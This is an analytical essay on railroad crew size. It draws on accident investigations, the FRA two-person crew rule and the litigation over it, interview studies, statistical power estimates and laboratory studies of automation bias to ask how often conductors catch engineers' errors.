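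A crew can normally use the previous signal to resolve this sort of ambiguity. But seven minutes had passed since the second signal, and the train had been standing at a station for most of that time. There was no reminder in the cab or on the platform, and no rule required the crew to confirm the earlier signal before leaving.

The crew's experience of the route also supported the wrong conclusion. The train met a clear signal after Aldershot more than 99 percent of the time. The crew knew that a passenger in a wheelchair would be getting off at Oakville, where the most convenient platform was beside track 1. They probably expected to reach that track by a faster crossover a little farther on, as VIA trains usually did. All three men could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from these facts, and two of them had seen the normal routing many times.

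The workers on track 2 should have made the crew doubt their reading of the signal, since a train with a clear signal should not find people repairing the line ahead. Instead, the crew sounded the horn repeatedly in a zone where trains normally kept quiet. Investigators inferred that the crew thought the workers were in the wrong place and concentrated on getting them to move. The crew may have assumed that the workers were using an older procedure, in which one person watches for trains and everyone clears the track when a horn sounds. Canadian National had suspended that procedure on such lines two months earlier but had not told VIA's crews. Seeing the workers might have corrected the mistake, but it seems to have distracted all three crew members instead.

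The agency rejected the possibility that the crew had failed to see the signal, partly because three people would each have had to miss it. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because anything that distracted one of them might have distracted the others too. The agency's other reasons were better: the crew were rested, the signal stood directly ahead, and its lights were flashing.

Canadian rules required the three men to call the signal's name aloud, but the locomotive had no voice recorder, so nobody can tell whether they misread it separately. Each may have looked at the lights and reached the same wrong answer, or one may have called out the wrong name and the other two accepted it.

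The third engineer may even have made matters worse. The TSB noted that a post between the windows can block the view from the middle seat, that three people may talk more than two, and that each may rely on the others to follow the rules. VIA did not train its crews to handle these risks, but there is no direct evidence that any of the risks affected this crew. It is also unclear whether drugs played a part. Toxicology tests found an opioid and a psychiatric drug, both of which can cause drowsiness, in the blood of the engineer in the conductor's role. The other two engineers were fit for duty.

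Canada's main-line railroads had no automatic system that would have slowed the train. Investigators tried a similar series of signals on a simulator at Amtrak, the US passenger railroad, using equipment that enforces speed limits. The equipment held the simulated train to 20 to 30 mph after the station stop and slowed it further at the third signal. The investigators concluded that any of several such systems "may have prevented this accident." According to Canadian Underwriter's *Transportation Safety Board recommends changes due to fatal Ontario VIA Rail accident* (2013), the Transportation Safety Board then recommended controls that would stop trains automatically when crews miss signals.

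It is less clear whether telling crews more about the line ahead would help. Canadian dispatchers deliberately tell crews little, so that they respond to the signals instead of their expectations. The investigators thought that knowing about the repair work might have led the Burlington crew to question their reading of the signals. But the investigators had seen information have the opposite effect two years earlier at Saint-Charles-de-Bellechasse, Quebec, where two VIA engineers knew the location of an oncoming train and did not expect to be sent into a siding. Their train entered the siding at about 64 mph through a switch with a 15 mph limit.

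Both people in a cab can miss a signal because they share the same view. In January 1999, three freight trains collided near Bryan, Ohio, after a crew in dense fog failed to obey restrictive signals. Even in fog, a conductor who knows the line well may realize that a signal is due and has not appeared.

### A conductor who did not intervene

Two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Goodwell, Oklahoma, at 10:02 a.m. on June 24, 2012, killing three of the four crew members. The eastbound train was supposed to wait on the main track while the westbound train turned into a siding. The eastbound train's engineer could not read the signals, and its conductor apparently was not looking at them. Union Pacific had qualified both for their jobs. The engineer had worked for the railroad since 1995, and the conductor had worked there for nine years.

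The engineer's eyesight had been failing for years. The NTSB's *Head-On Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains Near Goodwell, Oklahoma* (2013) traces his glaucoma, retinal damage and loss of color vision through his medical records. In 2009 he failed the railroad's standard tests for sharpness and color vision. Union Pacific recertified him anyway, partly on the basis of a phone call with his optometrist and its own color test, whose reliability nobody had established. A year later, another test found severe red-blindness, which would have made red, yellow and green signals all look yellowish. Less than three weeks before the collision, his vision with glasses and contact lenses measured 20/70 in one eye and 20/200 in the other, when the federal standard was 20/40 in each eye.

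The conductor's railroad medical records showed no such problem. Visibility was 10 miles, and tests after the accident confirmed that a person with normal sight could see every signal clearly. Unlike at Burlington, the two men at Goodwell did not share the weakness that made the engineer miss the signals, so an attentive conductor should have been an excellent check.

The train passed three signals that required it to slow down or stop. The engineer kept adjusting the throttle and brake as if all three were clear. Investigators later simulated a similar train in a laboratory, using an early version of the PTC system that Union Pacific was developing.

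| Milepost | The actual train | The simulated train with PTC |
|---|---|---|
| 487.9 | Passes a signal to slow to 40 mph, without slowing | – |
| 487.8 | – | The screen shows a required stop ahead |
| 487.4 | – | An alarm warns the crew |
| 485.7 | – | The system applies the brakes |
| 485.5 | Passes a signal to slow to 30 mph, without slowing | – |
| 484.6 | – | The train stops |
| 483.7 | Passes the stop signal at about 65 mph | – |
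| 482.2 | Hits the westbound train at 58 mph | – |

The simulated train stopped almost a mile before the stop signal. On the real train, the conductor had nearly five minutes between the first signal and the collision. Union Pacific's rules required him to use the emergency brake himself if the engineer did not respond to a reminder. Someone applied the emergency brakes only about eight seconds before the impact.

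The three signals gave the conductor closer to one chance to catch the error than to three, because a person who is asleep or absorbed in something else at the first signal may well be in the same state two minutes later. If he had missed each signal independently, with a chance of 1 in 100, he would have missed all three only once in a million times.

The NTSB concluded that the conductor was "disengaged from performing his duties" for reasons it could not determine. It reasoned that someone with nine years' experience was unlikely to have seen all three signals and chosen to do nothing. Records from the crew's known phone numbers showed no calls or messages around the time of the collision. The conductor and engineer had both worked irregular hours, but there was too little information to tell whether they were tired. Fire had destroyed the cab and the data from the leading locomotives,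 and had made autopsies and toxicology tests impossible. There was no recording of the crew's conversation. The conductor may have been asleep, ill or distracted, or he may have trusted the engineer.

The agency was more confident about the remedy than about the cause. It recommended crew resource management, training developed in aviation that teaches crews to share information and challenge each other's decisions, and said this would probably have improved the crew's coordination. That may be right if the conductor was awake and had become passive, but the training would have done little if the conductor was asleep. The case for PTC doesn't depend on what the conductor was doing, and the agency concluded without qualification that PTC would have prevented the collision.

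An earlier Canadian accident also involved an inattentive conductor. At 3:49 a.m. on February 16, 1995, a freight train in London, Ontario, ran into the back of a stationary one. The TSB's *Railway Investigation Report R95S0021* attributes the missed signal to the engineer, who had probably fallen asleep. It also found that the conductor "was not attentive to train operation" and did not provide the backup the engineer needed.

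The second person in the cab at DuPont, Washington, was there to learn the route. On December 18, 2017, an Amtrak train on its first day of passenger service over a new line entered a 30 mph curve at about 78 mph. Several cars fell from a bridge onto a highway, and three passengers died. The engineer had driven the line in that direction only once before. He told investigators that he knew about the curve and had planned to brake about a mile before it. But he missed the warning sign two miles before the curve, and then mistook a signal at the curve for an earlier one.

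Beside him sat a qualified conductor who was not yet qualified on that line. The conductor said he had been looking down at his paperwork just before the derailment. At 78 mph, a train covers the two miles from the sign to the curve in about 92 seconds. A conductor who knew the line might have noticed that the train should already be slowing. This conductor was still learning it and had less information to judge by, although a list of speed limits would have been enough for him to question the train's speed.

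The NTSB's 2019 report gave the probable cause as the track owner's failure to protect a dangerous curve while PTC was not working, which left an inadequately trained engineer free to enter it too fast. The report did not treat the conductor as the main problem, and it found that a working PTC system would have prevented the derailment. Two people were in the cab, but Amtrak had not put the conductor there to check the engineer.

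### A starting bell and a red signal

A second person can also start the error. On April 16, 1979, at Paisley Gilmour Street station in Scotland, a train's guard (roughly, a passenger conductor) rang a bell to tell the driver that the train was ready to leave. The train then left against a red signal and collided head-on with another train, killing seven people, including both drivers.

The guard rings the bell when the passengers are on board and the doors are safe. Before moving, the driver also needs a clear signal, which shows that the track ahead is free. The signal is usually already clear when the bell rings, so a driver can easily come to treat the bell as permission to go. British railway workers call this kind of mistake "ding-ding, and away".

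In such a case, the guard has failed to catch the error and has also contributed to it. Without the bell, the driver would probably have stayed where he was and might have looked at the signal again.

A guard could become a real check by looking at the signal before ringing the bell, if the signal is visible from where the guard stands. But the driver might then rely on the bell even more, knowing that the guard has looked. An automatic train stop avoids this problem. The TSB describes one on the Toronto subway, where an arm beside the track rises when the signal is red and trips the brakes of any train that passes. A similar device would have braked the train at Paisley as it passed the signal, but whether the train stopped in time would have depended on its speed and its distance from the other train.

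### A gap in positive train control

PTC would probably have prevented the collisions at Clarkston and Goodwell, but it does not protect against every collision between trains. On March 2, 2024, a Norfolk Southern freight train ran into the back of a stopped train in Lower Saucon Township, Pennsylvania. A third train then struck the derailed cars.

Railroads often need to let one train move up behind another, and they do this at restricted speed. PTC can enforce an upper limit on that speed, typically about 20 mph, but it generally has no exact position for the last car of the train ahead, so it cannot calculate when to brake. A train can therefore be within the PTC limit and still be going too fast for the distance the crew can see.

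A second person ought to be most useful here, since there is no automatic backup, but two people in the same cab also depend most on the same view here. On a curve or in heavy rain, both see the stopped car at nearly the same moment. The conductor can help most before that, by telling the engineer that the train is moving too fast for how far they can see.

### Why these cases cannot give a catch rate

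Investigators study these crews because their trains crashed. If a conductor notices a missed signal and the engineer brakes in time, there is usually no accident and no report. A collection of crashes that followed uncorrected errors will therefore include only cases in which the second person failed, no matter how often second people catch errors in general.

Suppose investigators find ten crashes in which the engineer missed a signal and the conductor did not correct the error. Assume for simplicity that every uncorrected miss leads to a crash. The engineers may have missed 1,000 signals and the conductors caught 99 percent of those errors, or the engineers may have missed only 20 and the conductors caught half. The ten crash reports could be identical in either case. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to count the errors that conductors caught.

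During the Clarkston investigation, another conductor told the NTSB that on several occasions he had woken the same engineer to respond to a signal or sound the horn at a crossing. These catches became known only because the engineer later had an accident while working with someone else. A successful check can also hide a danger, since the engineer stayed in service with a condition the railroad did not know about. Something similar may have happened before the Goodwell accident if other conductors had been calling out signals that the engineer could not see, but there is no record that they did.

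Crews have had good reason not to report passing a red signal. The Federal Railroad Administration's confidential system for reporting near misses protected many employees from punishment when they reported their own mistakes, but it did not cover this one. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a statement added to the Goodwell report that these crews were often the only people who could explain why it happened. Their reports would also have helped count how often one crew member caught another's error, although there may be nothing to report if the conductor speaks up before the train reaches the signal.

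Canada's figures are similarly limited because they leave out the misreadings that a colleague corrected within a few seconds. The TSB counted an average of 11 occurrences a year since 2002 in which a crew misidentified a signal, misinterpreted it or did not recognize it immediately. VIA also reported ten trains entering a crossover or siding too fast between 2005 and early 2012. One of them derailed in 2005 at about 65 mph on a 15 mph crossover less than three miles from the site of the 2012 Burlington accident. VIA normally had two engineers in the cab, so these events are good evidence that Burlington was not unique.

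A joint failure doesn't prove that the two people's errors were related. Two people whose errors are independent, and who each miss 1 restrictive signal in 100, would both miss about 100 of every million by chance. Investigators can show a link by finding a shared cause, as they did fairly convincingly at Clarkston. At Goodwell they found a cause for the engineer's failure but none for the conductor's, so the two failures may have been unrelated.

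Even when a shared cause is convincing, its importance is hard to judge without knowing how common it is among crews who stop safely. After a crash, investigators search both crew members' medical records and work schedules, but nobody looks as closely at the crews who stopped at the same signal that night. Some of those crews may also have had two people with sleep apnea. The Clarkston report can therefore explain one accident, but it does not show how much more often such a pair fails than a healthy one.

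The spread of PTC will change which accidents investigators see. In 2013 the NTSB listed 16 accidents since 2005, which killed 52 people in total, that the system could have prevented or made less severe. Where PTC now works, it will usually brake the train if the crew misses a stop signal. A larger share of the remaining crashes will come from situations that PTC does not cover, such as movements at restricted speed. Second crew members could then look worse in accident reports without having become less careful.

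## Errors caught on the job and accident rates by crew size

Most errors that a second crew member catches happen on ordinary trips that end safely. To learn about them, researchers have interviewed railroaders about how they help each other. Regulators and railroads have also compared the accident records of one-person and two-person crews. The interviews describe well how conductors catch mistakes but don't count how often they do, and the accident comparisons include too little one-person traffic to support firm conclusions.

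### What crews told researchers

*Cognitive and Collaborative Demands of Freight Conductor Activities* (Rosenhand, Roth and Multer, 2012) is a study of the conductor's job done for the Federal Railroad Administration. It used cognitive task analysis, a method for identifying what people in a complex job have to notice, remember and decide. The method relies heavily on asking experienced workers about difficult situations they have faced.

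Between January 2009 and April 2010, the researchers held six interviews with people from industry, labor and government, and three with directors of conductor training. They then spoke to 17 railroaders. Four were instructors at a national training academy, and 11, including three conductors and three engineers, worked at two Union Pacific yards in Texas. The other two were conductors with experience of mountain lines who were also state legislative directors for a union. Sessions lasted one to two hours, and the researchers looked for recurring themes and incidents that illustrated them. They visited rail yards but did not count errors on moving trains.

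Rosenhand and colleagues concluded that the conductor and engineer work as a "joint cognitive system", meaning they share the work of watching, remembering and deciding so closely that they often function as one unit. The conductor gives the reminders that the rulebooks require and also warns of hills, curves and crossings. On a steep descent, the conductor may have to apply the emergency brake quickly. One conductor said an extra 30 seconds could decide whether a heavy train stopped safely or derailed.

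Some of these checks are more independent than others. Conductors pointed out that they sit on the other side of the cab and sometimes see a signal or a person on the track slightly before the engineer does. This small difference in position can help on a curve, but not in fog. A conductor who knows the line can also help an engineer who is new to it. Because their knowledge differs, the conductor may catch a mistake that another newcomer would also make.

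At the start of a shift, the conductor collects the train's paperwork, makes a copy for each person and looks for errors. Both people then depend on one source, as they do with the two PTC displays. But one conductor described checking the papers against other facts about the train, which can catch errors in the originals. The listed speed limit for a loaded grain train may be too high because it reflects the type of train and not its weight, so the conductor works out the limit from the weight. The same conductor also compared the number of axles with the number on paper, since a mismatch could mean that a car was missing or that someone had attached an extra one.

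In one incident, a crew approaching a crossing saw a car going over it and thought it would get clear in time. Then the conductor noticed that the car's reversing lights were on. The train still hit the car, but the conductor's warning gave the engineer time to slow down and jump off. Two people who at first make the same mistake may therefore still benefit from each continuing to watch, because one of them may see something new that corrects it.

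The interviews also showed that the check is likely to be weak when a dispatcher reads out a new authority over the radio while the train is moving. The conductor has to write it down, read it back, explain it to the engineer and keep a record of signals, all while watching the track. The engineer is more likely to make a mistake when instructions change, which is also when the conductor is busiest. Less experienced conductors find this especially hard, and interviewees said it can take up to five years to become an expert.

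Rosenhand and colleagues recommended pairing less experienced crew members with more experienced ones. This should help a new engineer with an experienced conductor. It may do less for an experienced engineer whose conductor is new and reluctant to object. Several interviewees wanted training in crew resource management, partly to give new conductors the confidence to raise risks with senior engineers. Accident investigators had recommended this communication training after Goodwell.

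Fatigue was another common complaint. Conductors with little seniority often go to work at short notice. Interviewees said that the two crew members keep each other awake on long, uneventful stretches. Rosenhand and colleagues cite Frings (2011), who found that working in a team can offset some effects of fatigue. A conductor may therefore prevent errors by talking, even without catching any, but at least one crew member must be alert enough to start the conversation.

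These interviews have roughly the opposite bias to the accident reports. People remember mistakes that someone caught, especially dramatic ones, but if both people miss a restriction and nothing happens, they may never find out. The researchers also found participants through railroad managers and unions, who were unlikely to pick crews at random. The study is strong evidence that conductors catch some errors and a useful guide to how they do it, but it cannot show whether they catch 20 percent or 90 percent of them.

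### Teams, technology and working alone

When the Federal Railroad Administration (2022) proposed the two-person rule, it relied on five reports it had sponsored, including the one by Rosenhand and colleagues, and on the proceedings of a 2009 conference on teamwork in railroad operations. Contributors to the conference argued that crews perform better if they brief each other before a task and discuss afterwards what went wrong. They expected crews trained in this way to make fewer errors. They also warned that a person working alone has no colleague who might notice a mistake and loses the quiet periods in which two people can plan ahead.

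The conference's conclusions support training people to work together. They are weaker evidence about crew size, because comparing well-trained teams with poorly trained ones doesn't show how either would compare with one person. A railroad could add a second person and get little benefit if the two hardly communicate.

A 2009 study of locomotive engineers suggested that PTC could draw their attention to screens inside the cab and away from some of the cues they use to know where they are. These cues include landmarks and mileposts, and some engineers said they also used the vibration of a particular piece of track or the smell of a nearby farm. The Federal Railroad Administration also cites *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Inform Issues in Human Systems Integration* (Roth, Rosenhand and Multer, 2013) for the warning that crews should not rely too much on train control technology, because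 the engineer still has to run or stop the train safely if the technology fails.

According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, the agency identified eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform. Rosenhand and colleagues had earlier given several examples of work that PTC would leave to people. A conductor watches for obstacles that automated systems cannot detect, fills gaps in the engineer's knowledge, and helps with decisions such as where to stop without blocking a road. The conductor also deals with unexpected events and helps keep the engineer alert.

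Only part of the conductor's work is checking, and PTC does some of the same checking. If PTC would have stopped the train anyway, the conductor's warning may avoid an awkward stop but does not prevent a collision. The conductor's catches therefore matter most where PTC doesn't operate, has failed, or was never designed to help. The agency cited outages and cases in which the equipment failed to start properly.

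A passenger conductor can provide a limited check from outside the cab. The FRA noted that well-trained passenger conductors recognize landmarks and radio useful information to the engineer. A conductor in the coaches cannot see the signal ahead, but is less likely to be misled by the engineer's screens or by a signal that is easy to misread.

The agency also expects a second person to prevent some misconduct. An engineer may be less likely to use a phone, which federal rules restrict, if a colleague is watching. Errors prevented this way would not appear in a catch rate. But the colleague may also distract the engineer. The agency thought this was probably rare and that the deterrent effect balanced it, but it had no readily available figures.

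### Close calls in the public comments

The engineers' union asked its members to comment from the perspective of an engineer or conductor and told them, "Use your experience as your guide" (BLET, 2022). The resulting comments included many accounts of close calls, but the agency also received many form letters.

Roughly 6,730 of the comments the Federal Railroad Administration received used one of four form letters. That is about half of all the comments and, by the agency's estimate, more than half of those from individuals. The most common letter, which opposed one-person crews, appeared in about 3,658 comments. Another, written from the point of view of working train crews, appeared in about 2,574, and the other two appeared in about 469 and 29. Some people added their own experiences to a form letter, so the letters have some value as evidence. But the 2,574 copies of the statement that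 a partner helps get the job done can't be counted as separate observations of a conductor catching an error.

The individual accounts are more informative, though most concern help in an emergency. Besides the ambulance and the burning truck, one railroader described a winter collision with a car that ended up in a ditch. As the conductor, he could go to the driver while the engineer stayed on the locomotive to watch the brakes and talk to emergency services. Another was worried about an unventilated mile-long tunnel. If a train stops there, the crew has to uncouple the locomotives and drive out before carbon monoxide builds up, and he thought one person could not do this.

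A few comments bear more directly on whether a second person acts as a check. A conductor who had been a Navy medic said he had needed to have ill or exhausted colleagues taken off trains. A second person who is well can recognize such a condition when the engineer may not. One commenter collected statements from railroaders who said that satellite positioning could not always show which of two tracks a train was about to take, and that a second person could help notice a wrongly set switch. BLET and SMART-TD, the conductors' union, described several steps a lone engineer would have to perform when approaching a work zone, and the danger to people on the track if the engineer made a mistake.

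The incidents that the agency summarizes from unions and individual railroaders include few, if any, clear cases of a conductor correcting an engineer who had misread a signal or forgotten a restriction. Such catches surely happen; a colleague used to wake the Clarkston engineer, for example. People may leave them out because they seem too ordinary or would embarrass a colleague. Even so, the testimony is better evidence that two people can cope with emergencies than that one reliably catches the other's errors.

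One conductor with more than 19 years' experience complained that railroads do not keep track of accidents that two-person crews prevent. Such a record would have been more useful to the agency than more letters.

### What the accident data could not show

In 2019, the Federal Railroad Administration found that its data did not show one-person trains to be less safe. It also suggested that one-person crews might have contributed to the railroads' improving safety record, and said it knew of no earlier accident involving a one-person crew that a second person could have avoided.

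By 2022 the agency said it had relied too heavily on this lack of evidence, because too few trains ran with one person to produce meaningful data. The largest freight railroads used two people on all their main-line trains. Among smaller freight railroads, the agency had identified 14 with one-person operations in 2016 but only seven in 2021. The president of SMART-TD testified at the public hearing that the railroads often said no data showed two people to be safer, but that no data showed one person to be safer either.

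This was a reasonable correction. Without enough data on one-person trains, a clean record does little to show that they are safe, but the agency also can't show that they are dangerous. Railroads stressed this point after the 2022 proposal. Vantuono reports in *FRA Issues Crew Size NPRM* that their trade association objected to "a complete absence of safety justification."

The agency's accident form added to the problem. After a 2015 Amtrak derailment in Pennsylvania, the NTSB recommended that the form include the number of crew members in the controlling cab. The form already had a space for the number on the train, but on an ordinary passenger train that total includes conductors in the coaches, so an engineer alone at the controls would appear to be part of a larger crew. The NTSB also recommended using the new information to evaluate whether crew size regulations were adequate.

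Railroads argued in court that the agency should have collected these data before making a rule. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument because the NTSB had not told the agency to wait. The judges also doubted that the recommendation was strictly relevant, because the rule doesn't appear to require two people in the controlling cab. That may be legally sound, but a researcher would need to know how many people were in the cab to study the second person as a check on the engineer.

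The new entry alone would not be enough to calculate an accident rate. Someone would also have to record how many miles trains travel with one person in the cab and with two, including trips on which nothing goes wrong. The form would still not record errors that a conductor caught in time.

### Comparisons with Europe and the Indiana Rail Road

Supporters of one-person crews have looked for evidence where such crews are more common. The US rail industry paid the consulting firm Oliver Wyman to compare US and European railroads, and has used the comparisons to argue that trains can run safely with one driver. The Indiana Rail Road, a regional freight railroad, has run one-person trains since 1997. It was among the seven railroads the Federal Railroad Administration identified in 2021 and among those that challenged the rule in court.

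The agency objected to foreign comparisons partly because accident figures from other countries generally do not separate one-person trains from those with larger crews, so a rate for either is difficult to calculate. It also noted that trains, terrain and infrastructure differ. Some foreign one-person freight lines serve a single origin and destination, and most such trains do little switching and exchange few cars with other railroads. Many one-person passenger trains abroad do not cross roads or share track with freight trains. The agency considered Canada the most similar country. After the Lac-Mégantic disaster, Canada required at least two crew members on trains carrying tank cars of dangerous goods.

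A European accident rate shouldn't be applied to Nebraska, because a European driver may work with different signals, automatic protection and shorter trains, and any of these could make up for the missing colleague. The comparison shows that some railroads are safe without a second person in the cab, but not what would happen if a US railroad removed the conductor and changed nothing else. Canada's rule isn't evidence of an accident rate either, since a government may adopt a precaution after a disaster without knowing how well it works.

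The Indiana Rail Road is a closer match in equipment and regulation. Its nearly three decades of one-person trains make it unlikely that removing the conductor leads quickly and regularly to disaster on a railroad of that kind. But the agency objected that the experience of the few small and regional railroads with one-person trains may not apply to the major ones. A railroad is also likely to choose its simpler runs for one-person crews, so if those runs have few accidents, the reason may be the simpler runs rather than the crew size.

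A better comparison would follow similar trains on the same line, some with one crew member and some with two, and account for weather, speed, cargo and PTC. Even a careful study of this kind would need data from a lot of traffic.

### How many miles a comparison would need

In 2022 there were 1.34 accidents caused by human factors for every million train miles, according to the FRA. (A train mile is one train traveling one mile.) Suppose that a researcher compares one-person trains with this national rate and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real increase, using the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. If one-person trains have k times the normal accident rate, the number of accidents N to expect at the normal rate must satisfy, approximately:

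√N = (1.96 + 0.84√k) / (k − 1)

For a 20 percent increase, k is 1.2 and N is about 207. Dividing N by 1.34 gives about 155 million train miles. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical case in which seven small railroads each run 200,000 train miles a year with one-person crews.

| Increase in accidents | Accidents expected at the normal rate | One-person train miles needed | Years at 1.4 million train miles a year |
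|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 207 | 155 million | 111 |
| 50% | 36 | 27 million | 19 |
| 100% | 10 | 7.4 million | 5 |

Data from the seven railroads could therefore reveal a doubling of accidents within about five years, but detecting a 20 percent increase would take more than a century. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the trains are alike in every other way and that the normal accident rate is known exactly.

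If a conductor catches a share c of the errors that would otherwise cause accidents, removing the conductor multiplies those accidents by 1/(1 − c). At a catch rate of 50 percent, those accidents would double. But many human-factor accidents do not start with an engineer's error that a conductor could catch from the cab. For example, the conductor may have caused the accident by setting a switch wrongly. If a conductor can prevent only a fifth of the accidents by checking, doubling that fifth would raise the total by only 20 percent. The researcher would then need the full 155 million train miles to detect a check that works half the time.

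An increase in disasters is even harder to detect. For a type of accident that normally happens once in 100 million train miles, detecting a 20 percent increase would take data from about 21 billion train miles.

A record with no accidents may also be weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If a railroad runs 2 million train miles with one-person crews and has no human-factor accidents, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per million train miles, using the usual 95 percent limit, which is above the national rate. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of train miles in millions.

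This matters for the rule's exception for smaller railroads whose one-person trains were already at least two years old. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the agency considered two years long enough to judge an operation's safety. At the national rate, a railroad running 200,000 train miles a year would average about 0.54 human-factor accidents in two years and have about a 59 percent chance of having none. If its accident rate were twice the national rate, it would still have a 34 percent chance of having none. Two years may be enough to expose a badly run operation, but it is not enough to tell whether a second person would have made it somewhat safer.

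### Lac-Mégantic and Casselton

Two accidents in 2013 influenced the debate more than any accident rate did. At Lac-Mégantic, an engineer working alone parked a crude-oil train on a hill for the night, set too few hand brakes, and left. The train later rolled into the town with nobody on board and derailed. The derailment and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave their homes.

A second person might have prevented this by setting more hand brakes or by questioning whether there were enough. But the engineer had tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, which helped hold the train and gave a false result. A colleague who only watched the train stay still would have reached the same wrong conclusion. To catch the error, the colleague would have had to notice the flaw in the test or know how many hand brakes a train of that weight needed on that slope.

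Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the accident. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration blamed the engineer's failure to follow the rules and called the connection with crew size "tangential at best". But a second person is there partly to notice when the first one breaks a rule, so the engineer's failure does not settle whether crew size mattered. By 2022 the agency thought that several crew members working together could help prevent such a disaster. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from this one accident how likely a second person would have been to catch the error.

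In a footnote to its 2024 rule, the agency says that if a second crew member also fails to set enough hand brakes and the train runs away, this does not "negate the need for a second crewmember", because poor training or rules might be to blame. That reasoning holds for any single accident, but if failures with one person count in favor of the rule and failures with two people never count against it, accident reports cannot test whether the second person helps.

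At Casselton, North Dakota, a crude-oil train hit a grain train that had derailed. One of the trains had two crew members and the other had three. In 2016 the agency emphasized that members of one crew had helped keep the fire from spreading after the collision, and it reasoned that one person could not have done as much. In 2019 it said that a railroad running one-person trains could get similar results with a well-planned response that brought employees to the scene quickly. In 2022 it answered that argument by pointing out that no federal rule required freight railroads to have such a plan.

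Casselton is good evidence that extra people can be useful after an accident. It has little bearing on whether they catch errors, because a broken axle had derailed the grain train. It also can't show how a one-person crew would have performed, because neither train had one. Lac-Mégantic is more relevant to checking, but it doesn't establish whether a second person would have understood the brake test better than the first.

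### The judges' disagreement about missing data

When the railroads challenged the rule, the majority and the dissenting judge both accepted that the agency had no statistics showing that one-person crews are less safe, but they disagreed about whether it needed any.

The majority said that the law allows agencies to act without "gold-standard quantitative data". It found four reasonable grounds for the rule: longer trains combined with a rising rate of human-factor accidents, the research on crews, uncertainty about PTC, and the public comments. It also noted that the railroads had produced no evidence that a second person made trains less safe or that crew size made no difference. The majority reasoned that because serious accidents are rare, an agency that had to wait for statistical certainty would have to wait for crashes. In the calculation above, detecting a 20 percent increase would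 indeed take about 249 accidents on one-person trains, about 41 more than normal.

Judge Elizabeth Branch, in dissent, thought the agency was speculating and wrote that the rule rested on the "allegedly commonsense notion that two are better than one." The agency had found most of the same evidence insufficient in 2019, and Branch saw no adequate explanation of why it was now sufficient. The research identified safety concerns but did not connect crew size with accidents. The agency's source for longer trains was a May 2019 report covering 2008 to 2017, so it could not show what had changed since the withdrawal. Its evidence on the uncertainty of new technology came from a 2009 study that it had already considered.

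The dissent is convincing on the accident trend. Human-factor accidents rose from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles between 2013 and 2022, but nearly all US trains had at least two people throughout that period, so smaller crews cannot explain much of the rise. The rise might mean that engineers now need more help, or that second crew members were not preventing the growing types of accident, but the agency did not show which. The majority answered that the public comments supplied the missing evidence, but those comments mostly described emergencies and contained little about the causes of the trend.

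The majority has the better argument about the research. Interviews and close calls are evidence, even though they don't give us a rate, and it would be odd to ignore a case where a conductor woke an engineer in time. Based on the interviews, it is reasonable to expect that some extra errors would get through without a conductor. We can't tell from them whether the number is large, or whether PTC and an alerter would stop the errors a conductor would catch.

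With so little data, the outcome depended heavily on who had to prove what. The Ninth Circuit had held that the lack of data could not justify a one-person rule, and the Eleventh Circuit later held that a similar lack did not prevent a two-person rule. The two-person rule puts the burden of proof on any large railroad that wants to run trains with one person. The calculation shows why a railroad will find this burden hard to meet with accident statistics alone. The railroad will probably have to analyze individual hazards and show how it would control them.

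### Counting the errors that conductors catch

None of the crew studies, accident figures or public comments used in the rulemaking measures the share of an engineer's errors that the conductor catches. To measure it, a researcher would have to find all the engineer's errors, including those that caused no harm, and count how many the conductor caught. Accident reports don't include errors the conductor caught in time to prevent an accident, and close-call testimony leaves out most of the errors the conductor missed and doesn't record the total number of errors.

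PTC records might supply part of the answer, because a warning or an automatic stop could show that both people had let an error continue. But if the conductor speaks up before the system reacts, the record may look the same as one from a trip on which the engineer made no mistake. Researchers would also need sound and video from the cab to see who noticed a problem first. In 2022 the Federal Railroad Administration noted that inward-facing cameras were not mandatory and that many locomotives lacked them. It considered requiring them on freight locomotives as part of the crew size rule but decided not to.

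Starting with simulators would be more practical. Rosenhand and colleagues suggested using them to study teamwork and the effect of PTC displays on crews. Researchers could give the same trip to engineers working alone and to crews of two, introduce a wrong speed limit or an easily misread signal, and count how many people noticed. They would need to plant the errors in conditions where engineers actually make them, such as fog or the end of a night shift.

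The rule will produce some new data, because large railroads that win approval for one-person trains must report on their safety and operations every year. Those reports may eventually help measure accident rates, but they will cover only one-person trains, so they will not show how often a second person catches errors.

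## Laboratory experiments on pairs who monitor automation

In a laboratory, researchers can plant errors and count how many a pair catches, which nobody has yet done on working trains. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students who monitor a simulated aircraft or chemical plant. In several of them, two people did little or no better than one.

### One or two people with an automated aid

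Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output or actions without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong instruction from the system even though other instruments contradict it.

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, first tested whether an automated aid causes omission errors. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, she describes 80 students who each flew a simplified simulated aircraft. Half had an aid that announced events needing a response, but it stayed silent for six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved performance overall because it was usually right.

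Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. The "copilot" shared responsibility for watching the gauges and map but could not press the buttons. The copilot also had to do 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real copilot's other duties.

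The students knew that the gauges and map were always correct and that the aid could be wrong. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and pairs and individuals did not differ significantly on either.

If one person misses an average of 1.85 events out of six, or about 31 percent, two such people with unrelated errors would both miss about 10 percent, or 0.6 events. Judging by the spread of the scores, the experiment had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one event. It would therefore probably have detected a drop from 1.85 to 0.6, but it could easily have missed a drop to 1.5.

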